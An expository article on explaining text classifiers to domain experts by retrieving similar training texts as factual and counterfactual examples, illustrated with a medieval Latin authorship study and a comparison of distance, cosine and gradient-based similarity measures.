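# Explaining a text classifier to domain experts by retrieving similar training examples

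## What the method does and where it comes from

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews or the candidate authors of an anonymous letter. Programmers collect a training set of texts already labeled with the right class, and a learning algorithm adjusts the classifier to match those labels as closely as possible, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The resulting classifier is often accurate but usually hard to interpret, because it outputs a class, perhaps with a probability, and no reason for it.

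One way to explain a text's classification to domain experts is to show them similar texts from the training set. A search program finds the training texts whose numerical representations in the classifier are closest to that of the text being explained (the query text). Some of these texts come from the class the classifier predicted and some from another class. The experts, such as philologists or physicians, know the material well but may know nothing about machine learning.

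### Turning texts into numbers

A classifier computes with numbers, so every text first becomes a list of them, its representation. The older kind of representation rests on counting words or short runs of characters. The Latin word *terrae*, for instance, contains the character pairs te, er, rr, ra and ae, and the triples ter, err, rra and rae. Raw counts give too much room to items that turn up everywhere, and the usual remedy is a weighting called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its basic form the weight of item *t* in text *d* is

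$$w(t,d) = \mathrm{tf}(t,d) \times \log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(t)}$$

where tf is the number of times the item occurs in the text, *N* is the number of training texts and df is the number of training texts that contain the item. An item found in every text has weight zero, since log 1 = 0. For an item found in 10 texts out of 1,000, the formula multiplies the count by about 4.6.

Setzu, Corbara and colleagues (2023) tried the retrieval method on medieval Latin prose in *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications*. They weighted character pairs and triples in this way and kept the 1,000 most useful for telling the classes apart. Authorship researchers rely on such fragments because they assume that writers have little conscious control over them. The representation does not record where in the text each fragment appeared.

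A neural network builds its own representation of a text. A language model such as RoBERTa, which Setzu and colleagues also used, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token, and a simple final step predicts the class from the last layer's lists. *Interpretable by Design* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) gets one list for the whole text by averaging the penultimate layer's values over the tokens.

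TF-IDF weights are computed before the classifier is trained, so two different classifiers trained on the same weights would yield the same neighbours under a given distance formula. Training does shape a fine-tuned network's internal values. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of explanation by real examples, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) relay the warning that distances between raw inputs describe the data more than the model. The claim that the retrieved texts are similar "according to the classifier" is therefore much stronger for the network's internal values than for TF-IDF weights.

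### The retrieval procedure

With representations in hand, the method is short.

1. Run the classifier on the query text and note the predicted class.
2. Compute the representation of the query text and of every training text.
3. Measure the distance from the query text to each training text, for example with Euclidean distance, and sort the training texts from nearest to farthest.
4. Return the nearest text that belongs to the predicted class and the nearest text that belongs to another class.

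The first of the two returned texts is the factual and the second is the counterfactual. If φ(*x*) is the representation of the query text, ŷ its predicted class, and each training text *x*ᵢ has the label *y*ᵢ, then

$$\text{factual} = \underset{i:\,y_i=\hat{y}}{\arg\min}\; d(\varphi(x),\varphi(x_i)), \qquad \text{counterfactual} = \underset{i:\,y_i\neq\hat{y}}{\arg\min}\; d(\varphi(x),\varphi(x_i))$$

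The search can return more than one text of each kind. The training representations only need to be computed once, and each new query then requires one run of the classifier and one search.

Papers define counterfactuals slightly differently. Setzu and colleagues use the training text's label, as the formulas above do, while Poché and colleagues require the classifier to assign the counterfactual to a different class from the query text. The two rules give different results only for training texts that the classifier gets wrong. For example, if the classifier predicts negative for both the query text and a film review labelled positive, that review can be a counterfactual under the first rule but not the second.

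Setzu and colleagues suggest that an expert might use the retrieved texts to check whether the similarities fit what the expert already knows, for instance that the neighbouring documents come from the same historical period, or to discover similarities the expert had been unaware of. The second use is somewhat plausible because scholars and classifiers work from different evidence. A scholar who studies a disputed attribution asks whether the candidate could have known of the events in the text, and whether its opinions match his. The classifier has only the text, but it can compare the frequencies of a thousand small features at once, which no reader could tally. Still, two texts may lie close together because they share a topic, which an authorship classifier ought to ignore, and the expert can't tell this from the distance alone. Setzu and colleagues don't measure how often either use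 helps.

A factual example should help the expert see what the predicted class is like, while a counterfactual should help them gauge how little would have to change for the classifier to predict another class. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, illustrate the use of counterfactuals with a non-text example. An app predicts that a man of 80 kg who drank six units in one hour on an empty stomach is over the legal limit for driving. A good counterfactual is a man who was under the limit and differs only in having drunk over an hour and a half. A bad one is a woman of the same weight who drank 6.5 units over three hours on a full stomach. She was also under the limit, but she differs from the man in four ways, so the reader cannot tell which of them mattered.

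A retrieved text nearly always differs from the text being explained in many ways. Two real letters differ in hundreds of features, so the nearest letter of another class gives at best an upper bound on the difference needed to change the class, and a much smaller difference might have been enough. Good counterfactuals, which differ in only one or two features, are scarce even among short tabular records. Keane and Smyth compared records from different classes in 20 standard datasets, and in nearly all of them fewer than 1% of the pairs were this similar.

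Highlighting, the more familiar kind of explanation, marks the words or passages in the query text that contributed most to the prediction, but readers have to work out why they mattered. When readers are shown similar training examples instead, they can compare whole texts with the query and see features in context, though they still have to work out which shared features contributed to the prediction.

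### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" has at least three meanings in this literature, and confusing them can lead a reader to expect too much of a retrieved text. A film review quoted in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) can illustrate all three: "Manages to transcend the sex drugs and show tunes plot into something far richer". The review is positive, but the classifier predicted negative.

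In the first sense, the counterfactual is the nearest positive review in the training set. A real person wrote it, probably about another film, and the search program returns it unchanged. In the retrieval method, "counterfactual" has only this sense.

In the second sense, the counterfactual is an altered version of the query text itself. A program edits the review as little as possible until the prediction flips to positive. It might delete "sex drugs", run the classifier again, and keep editing if the prediction hasn't changed. Most research on counterfactual explanation concerns these synthetic counterfactuals. They can isolate a single decisive difference, which a retrieved text almost never can, but the program may produce something that nobody would write. Setzu and colleagues doubt that machine-made texts would help a scholar interested in real documents, and that seems right for disputed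 medieval letters.

Some methods combine the first two senses. DisCERN (Wiratunga, Wijekoon and colleagues, 2021) starts with the nearest real record of another class and copies its values into the query one feature at a time, most important first, until the prediction changes. In the worst case, it copies every value and the query becomes identical to that neighbour. The researchers tested it on tabular data such as loan and student records. Text poses a further difficulty, because changing some values in a list of TF-IDF weights may produce a list that matches no readable text.

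In the third sense, the query text stays the same and the training data change. Yang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of training texts whose removal before training would have flipped the prediction. For the review above, their search returned a single text, the negative review "An overstylized pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". Anyone contesting the prediction could point out that the resemblance is superficial. Sets this small are not typical. With word counts as features, the search found a set for 78% of the film reviews they tested, and those sets held 151 reviews on average. It found a set for only 12% of graded student essays.

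A training text's influence is the effect that removing it would have on a prediction. Retraining a classifier once for every training text takes too much computation, so researchers mostly approximate influence, as Yang and colleagues did. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) defines influence relative to three choices: the behaviour measured, the change made to the training example, and the training process run afterwards, which may be full retraining or only a local update. Different choices measure different things and can produce different rankings of the same training texts.

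The "melange" review has the same label as the wrong prediction, so the retrieval method would return it, if at all, as a factual. In the third sense, however, it is the text that the counterfactual question is about. A search for near texts measures only nearness, not influence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which builds a similar retrieval step into a language model, claims only that the model represents the retrieved training data much as it represents its own output. It treats whether those data influenced the output as a separate matter.

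### Origins in case-based reasoning

The method comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program solves a new problem by using similar old ones. In the standard cycle, the program retrieves the most similar past cases, reuses their solutions, revises the result where it does not fit, and retains the new case for later. Explaining an answer takes little extra work, because the program can show the retrieved case it based the answer on. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) compares this to doctors pointing to case studies to support a planned treatment.

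In 1999 Caruana and colleagues proposed using cases to explain a model that does not reason from cases. Their model was a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. According to Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, the program took the network's hidden-layer values for a new patient, computed the Euclidean distance to the corresponding values for every training patient, and picked out the closest. The factual half of the procedure above does the same with texts instead of patients. Caruana and colleagues reported neither detailed results nor a trial with users.

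Other groups measured distances between inputs but used the model to weight the features. In South Korea, also in 1999, Shin and Park published several ways to calculate these weights. One set a feature to zero and gave it more weight in the search the more the network's output changed. In *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, Nugent and Cunningham (2005) calculated separate weights for each query. They varied the query's features slightly, fitted a simple linear model to the original model's predictions for these variants, and used its coefficients as weights. They also made the classic argument that nobody disputes that real cases happened, so the user only has to judge whether they are relevant. They conceded that novices may be unable to judge this, because the similarity formula can contain much domain knowledge that they don't see. If that hidden knowledge is the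 obstacle, experts should find it easier to judge relevance.

The precursor of the counterfactual half is the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest case that belongs to a different class. Researchers in case-based reasoning knew of it for years but rarely displayed it. According to Poché and colleagues, explanation programs first used it to help choose a different case to display, one on the query's side of the class boundary. They know of only one method, Cummins and Bridge's KLEOR, that presented the unlike neighbour itself as an explanation, under the name "nearest miss".

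Keane and Kenny grouped much of this scattered work under the name "twin systems". In a twin system, a neural network and a case-retrieval program run side by side on the same dataset. The network makes the predictions, and the retrieval program explains them, using something the network has learned, typically its feature weights, to guide its search. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found 34 papers that fitted this description, covering 21 distinct systems. Fewer than five of all the papers they examined had adequately tested whether cases help users. Their definition originally covered only factual cases, and *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) widened it to include counterfactual ones. By this definition, the RoBERTa version of Setzu and colleagues' method is a twin system. Their version with TF-IDF weights and plain Euclidean distance lacks one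 component of a twin system, because its search uses none of the weights the classifier has learned.

Su and colleagues used the retrieved cases to make the prediction itself. They trained a neural network, extracted its representations, and replaced its final step with simpler classifiers. In one variant, the five nearest training texts vote on the class, so the neighbours shown to the user are the ones that determined the prediction. A twin system cannot guarantee this. Accuracy was largely comparable to that of the original networks on toxic-speech detection and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. For Flan-T5-large, one of the three networks tested, they found no significant difference.

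## A complete example: who wrote a medieval Latin letter

Scholars have argued since the nineteenth century over whether Dante Alighieri wrote the *Epistle to Cangrande*, a Latin letter to the lord of Verona that contains a commentary on the opening lines of the *Paradiso*. If he did, it is his only surviving analysis of the *Divine Comedy*. Corbara, Moreo and colleagues (2020), in *MedLatinEpi and MedLatinLit*, assembled 294 letters and 30 longer works in medieval Latin to train a classifier on the question. They chose writers close to Dante in period and culture, because a classifier trained only against very different writers would attribute anything vaguely like Dante's writing to him. Their classifier rejected his authorship of both the dedication and the commentary, giving probabilities of 37% and 2% that he wrote them.

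A philologist cannot check a prediction given only as two percentages. Setzu and colleagues, three of whom had worked on that classifier, tried three ways of explaining authorship predictions for texts from the same collections, one of which was to retrieve similar passages. Their retrieval example uses a letter of undisputed authorship instead of the disputed Epistle, so the reader can at least tell whether the prediction was right.

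### The passages and the two classifiers

The experiment uses five authors: Dante, Giovanni Boccaccio, the imperial chancellor Pier della Vigna, and two commentators on the *Comedy*, Benvenuto da Imola and Dante's son Pietro Alighieri. Corbara and colleagues give very uneven word counts for these authors.

| Author | Words in letters | Words in other works |
|---|---|---|
| Dante Alighieri | 6,061 | 30,546 |
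| Giovanni Boccaccio | 25,789 | 249,634 |
| Pier della Vigna | 65,004 | none |
| Benvenuto da Imola | none | 112,427 |
| Pietro Alighieri | none | 186,608 |

Setzu and colleagues deleted quotations from other writers and everything not in Latin. They then cut each text into passages of ten sentences, which gave 2,729 passages averaging roughly 250 words. They randomly assigned 90% of the passages to the training set and the other 10%, about 273, to the test set, keeping the proportion of each class the same in both.

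They randomly divided passages rather than whole works, so passages from the same book could end up in both the training and test sets. Boccaccio's *Genealogia deorum gentilium* alone runs to almost 200,000 words, so for nearly any test passage from it, the training set contains others with the same names and subjects. In the earlier study, Corbara and colleagues had kept every part of a tested document out of training. Because of this overlap, the scores below may somewhat overstate how well the classifiers would do on a newly found text.

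The task is authorship verification, a yes-or-no question about one candidate: Dante or not Dante? The first classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM). It takes the TF-IDF weights of the 1,000 selected character pairs and triples, multiplies each by a coefficient learned in training, and adds up the results:

$$h(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

Here *x* is the list of TF-IDF weights, *w* the list of coefficients and *b* a constant. If *h* is above zero, the SVM labels the passage "Dante". The second classifier is a RoBERTa model already trained on a large amount of Latin, which Setzu and colleagues trained for five more rounds on their own passages. Unlike the SVM, it accepts at most 512 tokens, so they cut off the end of any longer passage.

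Both classifiers reached an accuracy of .985, or about four mistakes in the whole test set. That is less impressive than it looks. Dante wrote only about 5% of the words, so a program that answered "not Dante" every time would already be right about 95% of the time. The F1 score is a better guide here, because it gives no credit for the easy rejections:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP counts the passages by Dante that the classifier recognised, FP the passages by others that it assigned to Dante, and FN the passages by Dante that it missed. The program that always answers "not Dante" has an F1 of 0. The SVM scored .894 and RoBERTa .900, a difference of about one passage.

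### The three letters

Setzu and colleagues drew one query text at random from the test set. It comes from a letter that Pier della Vigna wrote for Emperor Frederick II, telling the princes of the world bad news from the Holy Land. A people driven from its home by the Tartars had stormed Jerusalem, and the Christians, now allied with the sultans of Damascus and Kerak, were at war with the sultan of Egypt. Both classifiers correctly classified the text as not by Dante.

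The researchers then searched the training passages by Euclidean distance, once using the TF-IDF weights and once using the values in RoBERTa's last hidden layer. They kept one factual and one counterfactual example from each search.

The factual example is a letter from Boccaccio to an official of the king of Sicily. Boccaccio recalls longing to go home from Naples while a nobleman pressed him to stay with the queen's support. He also recalls visiting a learned Franciscan and baring his head before him. The counterfactual example is a letter in which Dante refuses to return to Florence from exile on humiliating terms. Dante writes that a man who preaches justice should not pay money to those who wronged him, and that he can look at the sun and the stars from anywhere.

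Both classifiers led to the same two letters. Character counts and a neural network's internal values have little in common, and there were more than 2,000 candidates for the factual, so the agreement is unlikely to be chance. Setzu and colleagues do not investigate why it occurred, and a single query can't show whether the two representations often agree.

The factual can be by Boccaccio, even though Pier wrote far more of the letters than anyone else, because the predicted class is only "not Dante". Setzu and colleagues call the choice of Boccaccio curious in the first version of their paper, but the class combines four authors, and a passage by any of them can be the factual. The classifier is not trained to tell Pier from Boccaccio, so an expert who wants to know what is typical of Pier needs one that chooses among all five authors. Setzu and colleagues did train such classifiers, with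 accuracies of .989 for the SVM and .978 for RoBERTa, but they show no retrieved passages for them. If such a classifier correctly attributed the letter to Pier, the factual would have to be another of his letters, and the counterfactual could come from any of the other four authors.

Setzu and colleagues found that Pier's and Boccaccio's letters both refer repeatedly to religious orders and political relations, although their themes at first seem unrelated. They printed the religious references in bold and the political ones in italics. They considered Dante's letter much further from the query in subject, but still found a few political terms in it, such as *patriam* (homeland) and *honori* (honour).

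More similarities are easy to find. Pier and Boccaccio lived a century apart, but their letters each name a Frederick and mention the kingdom of Jerusalem or its crown. The main weakness of the example is that a determined reader could probably find as much in common between almost any two letters from medieval courts. Setzu and colleagues read the letters themselves, knowing which ones the search had returned, and did not read randomly drawn letters for comparison, the obvious control against chance similarities. They also did not show the letters to any philologist who had not worked on the study. The example demonstrates that the procedure runs on real historical texts and returns something a scholar can read, but it is hardly evidence that the similarities are meaningful.

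They also tried to point the reader to the relevant places by colouring n-grams in the texts. Blue marked the ten n-grams whose values differed least between the query and the factual, red marked the ten that differed least between the query and the counterfactual, and violet marked n-grams common to all three letters. They call this a very elementary illustration. Its obvious flaw is that the values of an n-gram can be close because both writers use it heavily or because both hardly use it, and in either case the SVM's coefficient for it may be near zero.

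### Genre as a rival explanation

More simply, all three texts are letters. By the word counts above, letters make up about 14% of the writing by the four other authors and 17% of Dante's. Two passages drawn at random, one from each class, would both be letters only about one time in forty. So nearness in these representations is probably related to genre, and perhaps to the subjects and formulas that go with it.

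Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Probing tests whether a neural network's representation contains a given piece of information. Setzu and colleagues took the internal values RoBERTa computed for each passage and trained a second, very simple classifier, the probe, to predict from them whether the passage came from the letters or from the other works. The probe was right for 97.9% of the passages it had not seen. They concluded that RoBERTa encodes genre.

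The probe's score of .979 should be compared with a baseline. Always answering "not a letter" would score about 86%, but a stricter baseline accounts for authorship, because the RoBERTa model in this experiment had learned to name the author, and three of the five authors wrote in only one genre here. A probe that could detect only the author, and guessed that author's more common genre, would be right about 95% of the time. On the test set of about 246 passages, the actual probe got around seven more right than this baseline would. RoBERTa's values probably do carry some information about genre beyond the author's identity, but .979 overstates how much.

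Probes for other features did worse:

| Feature the probe had to predict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Letter or other work | .979 |
| Presence of a given sequence of parts of speech | .821 to .882 |
| Presence of a given pattern of long and short syllables | .601 to .670 |
| Which of six groups the passage's function words put it in | .617 |
| Which of six groups its word lengths put it in | .487 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since guessing among six groups is harder than guessing between two. Still, function words such as *et* and *sed* are a classic marker of personal style, and the probe recovered them only moderately well.

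A probe can succeed on information that the classifier doesn't use. Genre alone would be almost useless for the Dante question, because Dante wrote about 6% of the words in the letters and 5% of those in the other works. It would be very useful for choosing among the five authors, since none of the letters in this dataset are by Benvenuto or Pietro. Topic is harder to rule out in either task, because subjects such as Dante's exile and Pier's crusading news could identify the author regardless of style.

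The references to princes and friars may accompany a real resemblance in style, or the search may simply have matched one piece of court correspondence with another. In the 2024 journal version, Setzu and colleagues added that an expert could take the thematic matches as a warning that the classifier may be exploiting subject matter, which authorship research tries to avoid. The retrieved letters might therefore be most useful for catching a classifier that relies on topic rather than style.

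### How the method compared with feature ranking and probing

The researchers say that retrieval leaves readers to find most of the similarities themselves, which can be difficult and slow. Their other two methods have different weaknesses.

Feature ranking orders the n-grams by the size of their SVM coefficients. Setzu and colleagues demonstrated it on a separate task, deciding whether two passages have the same author from the differences between their n-gram weights. By far the largest coefficients belonged to *ae* (−4.8) and to *ae* at the end of a word (−4.0), so a difference in how often two passages use *ae* counts strongly against a common author. The researchers suggest this is because medieval writers were replacing the classical *ae* with a plain *e*. Among the retrieved letters, Pier's has *Terrae Sanctae*, while Boccaccio's has *sacre theologie* and Dante's *que fame*. A scholar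 comparing the letters for shared themes could easily miss this difference. The spelling could also be the habit of a copyist or a modern editor, and Corbara and colleagues had to merge *u* and *v* throughout the collections because editors follow different conventions for them.

The ranking described the SVM well overall. When the researchers set the largest coefficients to zero one after another, the SVM became useless after very few removals, much sooner than when they removed n-grams in random order. The ranking was less helpful for explaining single predictions. In four sample pairs, the top n-grams had high or low values whether or not the pair shared an author. Each prediction is the sum of many small contributions, and a list of ten n-grams leaves most of them out.

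Probing can reveal what a neural network encodes, but someone must first think of the feature, and a program must be able to extract it from the texts. Setzu and colleagues see the three methods as complementary because ranking and probing identify the linguistic features and the retrieved passages show them in context. Their example only weakly supports the claim about retrieved passages, because they mostly found themes in the letters, not the n-grams that the SVM uses. They judge the explanations largely insufficient even for a small dataset with five authors, and expect that combining the methods would reduce the problem but not solve it. They suggest a tool that highlights features in the disputed text and retrieves other passages where a chosen feature is strong. They would also like explanations in prose, the form that humanities scholars know best.

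### Later work on explaining authorship classifiers

Later studies have tried to address several of these complaints, though mostly with online texts. In *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution*, Alshomary, Ri and colleagues (2024) tried to spare readers the search for similarities. They started with a neural network that gives nearby representations to texts by the same author. They grouped similar training authors into clusters and used language models to describe the style of the training documents. They then assigned each cluster the descriptions most characteristic of its members, such as "rhetorical questions". To explain a new document, the program reports the style of the nearest clusters but doesn't show the reader any of their texts.

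Four hired annotators read a query document and tried to pick which of three candidates was by the same author. On the cases that the network had got right, their average accuracy rose from 57% without explanations to 77% with them. On the cases it had got wrong, a fifth of the total, they missed the right candidate with or without the explanations. The study used only 40 tasks, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern is worrying for a scholar with a disputed text, who cannot know whether the network has got it right. The researchers also found that the network's distances between authors correlated more strongly with separate measures of style than with measures of topic, though the correlation with topic was fairly high too.

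Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *IXAM*, turned the idea into an interactive tool similar to the one Setzu and colleagues wished for. The user sees the texts as points on a two-dimensional map, zooms in on a region, asks for the style features its authors share, and has the tool highlight where those features occur in the texts. Three graduate students judged whether an authorship model's answers were right, in five tasks with the older fixed descriptions and five with the new tool. With the tool, they agreed much more often on which features mattered (38% overlap, against 3%), and they were less confident when the model was wrong. Their average accuracy did not change. The tool always came second, after a demonstration by one of the researchers, so practice may explain some of the difference. The researchers concede that the explanations may convince a reader without reflecting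 how the model reached its answer.

Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues (2025), in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification*, built the explanation into the prediction. Their system first computes a similarity *s* between two texts from over 600 countable features, such as function words and sequences of parts of speech. A neural network then predicts how far off this score is, and the system adds the correction *r*:

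$$\text{final score} = s + r$$

Above a chosen threshold, the answer is "same author". Anyone can check the countable features by going back to the text and counting them. On Amazon reviews, the features alone had an area under the ROC curve of .71, where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the correction, it was .90, close to the .91 of a purely neural model.

The price is that the correction itself remains opaque. Zeng and colleagues measure how much of a "same author" answer comes from the readable features as

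$$\frac{1+s}{1+s+|r|}$$

which averaged .65 on Reddit comments, counting a mirror-image formula for "different author" answers. This can mislead. In one of their examples, *s* was .20 and *r* was .82. With a threshold of .5, the readable features alone would have given the wrong answer, "different authors", and only the network's correction reversed it. The formula still credits the readable features with .59 of the result.

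Their way of choosing which features to show is a clear improvement on the ten coloured n-grams. They express each feature as its distance from the average of a background collection, and for a pair with values *v*₁ and *v*₂ they rank the features by

$$|v_1| + |v_2| - |v_1 - v_2|$$

If both values lie on the same side of the average, this score is twice the smaller of their distances from it. If they lie on opposite sides, the score is zero. A feature therefore ranks high only when both texts are unusual in the same direction. For example, two pieces of fan fiction both used passive clauses far more than average, with values of 2.7 and 4.6, for a score of 5.4. An n-gram that is ordinary in both texts would score near zero, even if its two values were almost the same. The same formula could rank the features that a retrieved letter shares with the query. Zeng and colleagues have not tested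 any of this with users.

*From Genes to Tokens* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) addresses feature ranking instead. It borrows from genetics, where researchers test very many genes for a link with a trait, and tests each word or n-gram separately for a link with an author. Among thousands of candidates, some will match an author by chance, so the method corrects for the number of tests.

The confusion of style with subject has been harder to fix. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) reports that neural authorship models still link authors to topics, and that a single network typically mixes style and content. It trains one network for style and another for content, and adds a third component that keeps the two representations independent and gives its reasons in ordinary language. A natural next step for the retrieval method would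 be to search for neighbours in the style representation alone. However, a representation of style entirely free of content may not be possible. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) treats whether the two can be separated as an open question, and cites earlier work that found it difficult to change a text's style while preserving its content.

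## Choosing how similarity between texts is measured

Setzu and colleagues ranked the Latin passages by Euclidean distance. Other common measures can rank a different text first, even with the same classifier and training set. The ranking also depends on which numbers represent each text, since a neural network produces several sets of them.

### Distance, dot product and cosine

Let *a* and *b* be the lists of numbers for two texts, and let the norm ‖*a*‖ be the square root of the sum of the squares in *a*. The standard formulas are Euclidean distance, the dot product and cosine similarity:

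$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2} \qquad a\cdot b=\sum_i a_i b_i \qquad \cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Similar texts have a small Euclidean distance but a large dot product or cosine similarity. Cosine similarity depends only on the proportions within each text's list of numbers. If someone pasted a text twice into the same file, its word counts would double. Its distances to other texts and its dot products with them would change, but its cosine similarities would stay the same.

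The choice of similarity measure matters most when texts differ in length. In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) searched for the training headline closest to "kerry widens lead in california, poll finds (reuters)". Cosine similarity on the inputs returned "reuters poll: bush holds two-point lead over kerry (reuters)", while Euclidean distance returned "in brief".

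Simple word counts are enough to reproduce this odd result. The squared distance between two lists is

$$d(a,b)^2=\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2-2\,(a\cdot b)$$

The Kerry headline has eight different words, so its squared norm is 8. "In brief" has a squared norm of 2 and shares one word with the Kerry headline, so the squared distance between them is 8 + 2 − 2 = 8. The poll headline shares four words with the Kerry headline, but its other words and the repeated "reuters" raise its squared norm to 12, so the squared distance is 8 + 12 − 10 = 10. The almost empty headline is therefore closer by Euclidean distance, while the poll headline has the higher cosine similarity, 0.51 compared with 0.25.

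Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank the texts in the same order if the program first divides every vector by its norm, because all norms are then 1 and the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(*a*, *b*). Many TF-IDF programs do this by default, so it is worth checking before attributing good or bad results to either formula.

### Inputs, hidden layers and gradients

For a neural network, the search can compare the inputs, the values in the last hidden layer, or the values in all hidden layers joined into one list. The last hidden layer is closest to the prediction, and earlier layers may keep distinctions that are no longer needed for the prediction.

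It can also compare gradients. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that is large when the prediction fits a text's label badly. The gradient for a text lists how fast the loss on that text would change with each parameter. Gradient cosine is the cosine similarity between two such lists:

$$\mathrm{GC}(z,z')=\cos(g,g')$$

Here *z* and *z′* are two texts with their labels, and *g* and *g′* are their gradients. The query text has no label, so the program uses the predicted class instead. Gradient cosine is high when a training step on one text would change the parameters in nearly the same direction as a step on the other.

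Influence functions, a common way to approximate the effect of removing a training text, also start from gradients. They compute *g* · *H*⁻¹*g′*, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and do not divide by the norms.

### Three minimal tests

Hanawa and colleagues compared 14 measures on two image datasets, two text datasets and two datasets of tables. The text datasets were TREC, with questions in six classes, and AGNews, with news headlines in four. They trained logistic regression and neural networks on each dataset and repeated every test ten times with 500 query items. They considered the three tests minimal requirements, so failing one counts against a measure, but passing them all doesn't prove that it gives good explanations.

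The model randomisation test checks whether a measure depends on the trained model. The researchers ranked the training items by similarity to a query, once with the trained model and once with a copy whose parameters were random. The two rankings should have a correlation near zero. Measures that compare only inputs don't use the model, so their correlation is exactly 1. All the gradient measures passed. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity passed when applied to the last hidden layer but failed when applied to all hidden layers. They failed only because of high correlations on images and tables. For the text networks, the correlations were between .12 and .26.

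The identical class test checks whether the training item most similar to a query belongs to the class the model predicted for that query. The identical subclass test is stricter. The researchers randomly merged the original classes into two larger ones, trained a model to tell only those two apart, and checked whether the most similar item came from the query's original class. The scores below are the shares of queries that passed each test, averaged over all datasets and models.

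| Measure | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, inputs | .615 | .644 |
| Euclidean distance, last layer | .880 | .631 |
| Euclidean distance, all layers | .848 | .691 |
| Cosine similarity, inputs | .669 | .621 |
| Cosine similarity, last layer | .888 | .636 |
| Cosine similarity, all layers | .871 | .738 |
| Dot product, last layer | .579 | .284 |
| Influence functions | .372 | .309 |
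| Gradient cosine | .996 | .753 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine. However, its near-perfect score on the identical class test matters little here, because the retrieval method searches for the factual only among texts of the predicted class and so passes this test with any similarity measure. The identical subclass test is more relevant, because an expert who sees a factual already knows its class and wants to know whether it resembles the query in some further way. On that test, gradient cosine scores only slightly higher than cosine similarity on all layers (.753 against .738), and both scores vary considerably between datasets.

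The results for the two text networks are more useful here than the averages:

| Measure | AGNews, class | AGNews, subclass | TREC, class | TREC, subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, inputs | .47 | .49 | .73 | .82 |
| Cosine similarity, last layer | .85 | .54 | .89 | .75 |
| Cosine similarity, all layers | .84 | .59 | .90 | .77 |
| Influence functions | .24 | .25 | .29 | .31 |
| Gradient cosine | 1.00 | .65 | 1.00 | .81 |

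On AGNews, choosing a random headline from the correct merged class would pass the subclass test about half the time, if the four original classes are equally common. The last layer scored .54, which is barely better. A network trained to separate two broad classes doesn't need to keep finer distinctions in its last layer, so a training example retrieved using that layer may have little in common with the query beyond the predicted class. On TREC, plain cosine similarity on the inputs did as well as gradient cosine, perhaps because phrases such as "how many" already reveal the type of question.

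These text networks had at most 27,000 parameters, compared with more than a hundred million for RoBERTa, so the exact scores may not hold for current classifiers.

### Why some measures keep returning the same texts

Influence functions did no better than chance on AGNews, where a random headline has the right class about one time in four. For the Kerry headline, they returned a story from the sports class about a Greek judoka who died after falling from a balcony.

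The cause is the missing division by the norms. A dot product can be written as

$$a\cdot b=\|a\|\,\|b\|\cos(a,b)$$

For a given query, ‖*a*‖ is the same for every training text, so the ranking depends on ‖*b*‖ times the cosine. A text with a norm of 50 and a cosine of 0.1 scores 5, while one with a norm of 2 and a cosine of 0.9 scores only 1.8. A few texts with huge norms can therefore rank first for almost any query. Influence functions have the same form once *H* is split evenly between the two gradients. Hanawa and colleagues found that only items with extreme norms were retrieved in their image experiment, although such items were rare in the training set.

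For logistic regression, the norm of a text's gradient is the norm of its input vector times the size of the classifier's error on it. Texts with large gradients are therefore often long, mislabelled or unusual. They may interest someone cleaning the training data, but they are poor choices when a user asks for similar texts.

Dividing by the norms corrects much of this problem. When Hanawa and colleagues converted influence functions to a cosine measure, the AGNews score rose from .24 to 1.00 on the class test and from .25 to .56 on the subclass test. Euclidean distance doesn't favour large norms, but it can favour small ones (see "in brief").

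### Weighting features by what the classifier learned

Plain distance between TF-IDF vectors reflects the corpus more than the model, because it ignores the coefficients that a linear classifier such as the Latin SVM has learned. It therefore doesn't distinguish n-grams that decide the prediction from those that hardly affect it.

A small example with three features shows how much this can matter. Suppose the classifier has learned the coefficients (4, 0.1, −3). The first feature counts strongly for the positive class, the third strongly against it, and the second has almost no effect. The query is (0.5, 0.9, 0.1), which the classifier labels positive. Multiplying each difference by its coefficient gives the weighted distance

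$$d_w(x,x')=\sqrt{\sum_i \big(w_i\,(x_i-x'_i)\big)^2}$$

| Training text | Label | Features | Plain distance | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| B | negative | (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) | 0.41 | 1.63 |
| C | positive | (0.3, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The factual is C by plain distance and A by weighted distance. C matches the query on the second feature, which barely affects the classifier's score, but differs on the first, which matters most. A differs from the query only on the second feature. If the constant term is zero, the classifier gives the query a score of 1.79, A 1.72 and C 0.99, so A's score is also the closest to the query's.

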